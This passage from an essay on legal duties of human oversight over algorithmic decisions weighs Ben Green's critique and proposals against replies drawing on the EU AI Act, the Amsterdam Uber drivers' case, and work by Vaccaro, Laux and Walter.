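The agency would then test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the work. It would publish the results, and a democratic body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

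### What defenders of oversight duties can reply

Some of the law has improved since the 2022 survey. California now defines human involvement, and Article 14 places duties on the company that designs the system as well as on the person watching it. But Green also complained that no policy required testing people and the algorithm together before use, and the laws described here still don't require it. The AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to describe their human oversight in an assessment before they use certain high-risk systems, though they don't have to show that the oversight works.

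A legal duty to review can also be useful when the review itself is bad. Three Uber drivers won in Amsterdam because the law required meaningful human involvement and Uber couldn't prove there had been any. Without Article 22, they would have needed another ground to object to how Uber had decided. The duty helps most when people know what happened to them and have a union or a lawyer, and it does little for a rejected applicant who never learns that software read her form.

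Green's evidence may not apply to every reviewer, because much of it comes from tasks in which people predict something from roughly the same information as the algorithm. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person helped when people were better judges than the algorithm. A reviewer who can phone an applicant may also be a better judge. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

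Others defend human judgement for reasons besides accuracy. Rules can't anticipate every circumstance, and someone with an unusual case may be owed a decision by a person who can take that into account. Green accepts this for decisions that need discretion, so he would keep algorithms out of some of them. Johann Laux, in his work on Article 14, would design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased, for example by having several people decide together, limiting how long they serve and letting others challenge what they do.

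Both sides could support a duty to show that review works before anyone relies on it, so they are closer than Green's title suggests. Walter's rule, to use human overseers only where they have proved effective, amounts to the same duty. A large welfare agency can afford to meet this duty by running experiments with its own staff, but a town of 5,000 people probably can't and would have to rely on tests done elsewhere with other reviewers.

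Public approval is the less certain half of Green's proposal. A council that receives forty long reports a year, each recommending a system a department already wants, may well approve them all unread. The published reports would still be useful, because a journalist or a claimant's lawyer could later compare the promised error rates with the actual ones.
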